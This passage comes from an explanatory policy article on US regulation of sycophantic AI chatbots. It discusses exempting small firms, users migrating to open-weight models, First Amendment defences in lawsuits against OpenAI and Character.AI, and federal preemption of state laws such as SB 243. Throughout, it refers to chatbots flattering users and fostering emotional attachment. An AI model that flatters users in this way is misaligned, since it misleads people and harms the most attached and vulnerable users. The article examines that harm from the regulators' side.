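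Exempting small firms works less well for sycophancy, because it would leave out some of the chatbots that most need a rule. A small company can build a companion app on another company's model, and affection may be the main thing it sells. SB 243 has no revenue threshold, which makes sense for a law about companion chatbots.

Users who want flattery could also move to a model the rules don't cover, such as an open-weight model on their own computer. Suppose a rule cuts harm by 60% for each user who stays, but each user who leaves switches to a chatbot that does twice the original harm. The rule still reduces total harm if fewer than 37.5% of users leave. After OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some users did rebuild it elsewhere, but only 0.1% had been choosing it each day. A moderate rule would probably drive away few people, but they might be the most attached and the most at risk, in which case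 counting users would understate the problem.

### Free speech

The First Amendment protects speech from the American government, and a chatbot's answers look a lot like speech, so AI companies could invoke it as a defence. This has already come up in the Florida State University case, where the widow argues that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In May 2025, at an early stage of a mother's suit against the company behind Character.AI, another federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Higher courts have yet to settle the question.

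If a state punished chatbots for agreeing with users about politics, it would be regulating opinions, and a court might well strike the law down. Rules that require a company to test its model, report the results or tell users that they are talking to a machine do not restrict the chatbot's answers, so they have a better chance of surviving, though companies can challenge compulsory disclosures too. Misleading advertising has no free-speech protection, which is another reason for the states to focus on what OpenAI said about ChatGPT.

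### Federal preemption

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that sought to preempt state regulation of AI, and followed it in March 2026 with a legislative framework for Congress. The case for a single national rule has some merit. The Hoover Institution counts about 370 AI-related measures introduced in state legislatures in 2026, and a company can't easily train a different model for each state.

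But a president can't repeal a state law by order. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and in December the California laws were still in force. A federal law would also have to replace the rules it removed. Wheeler thinks the administration's framework "comes up empty" on who controls the companies. If Congress preempted the states on those terms, companies would have a single set of rules that required very little of them.

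The effect of a federal statute on state law would depend on its wording. A statute that displaced only laws written specifically for AI would end SB 243 and SB 53 but leave intact most of the claims in the October suits, which rest largely on general laws against deceiving consumers. A broader statute could stop those claims too. Thomas sees room for a bargain in which companies get a single national standard and those who want stricter safety get enforceable rules.
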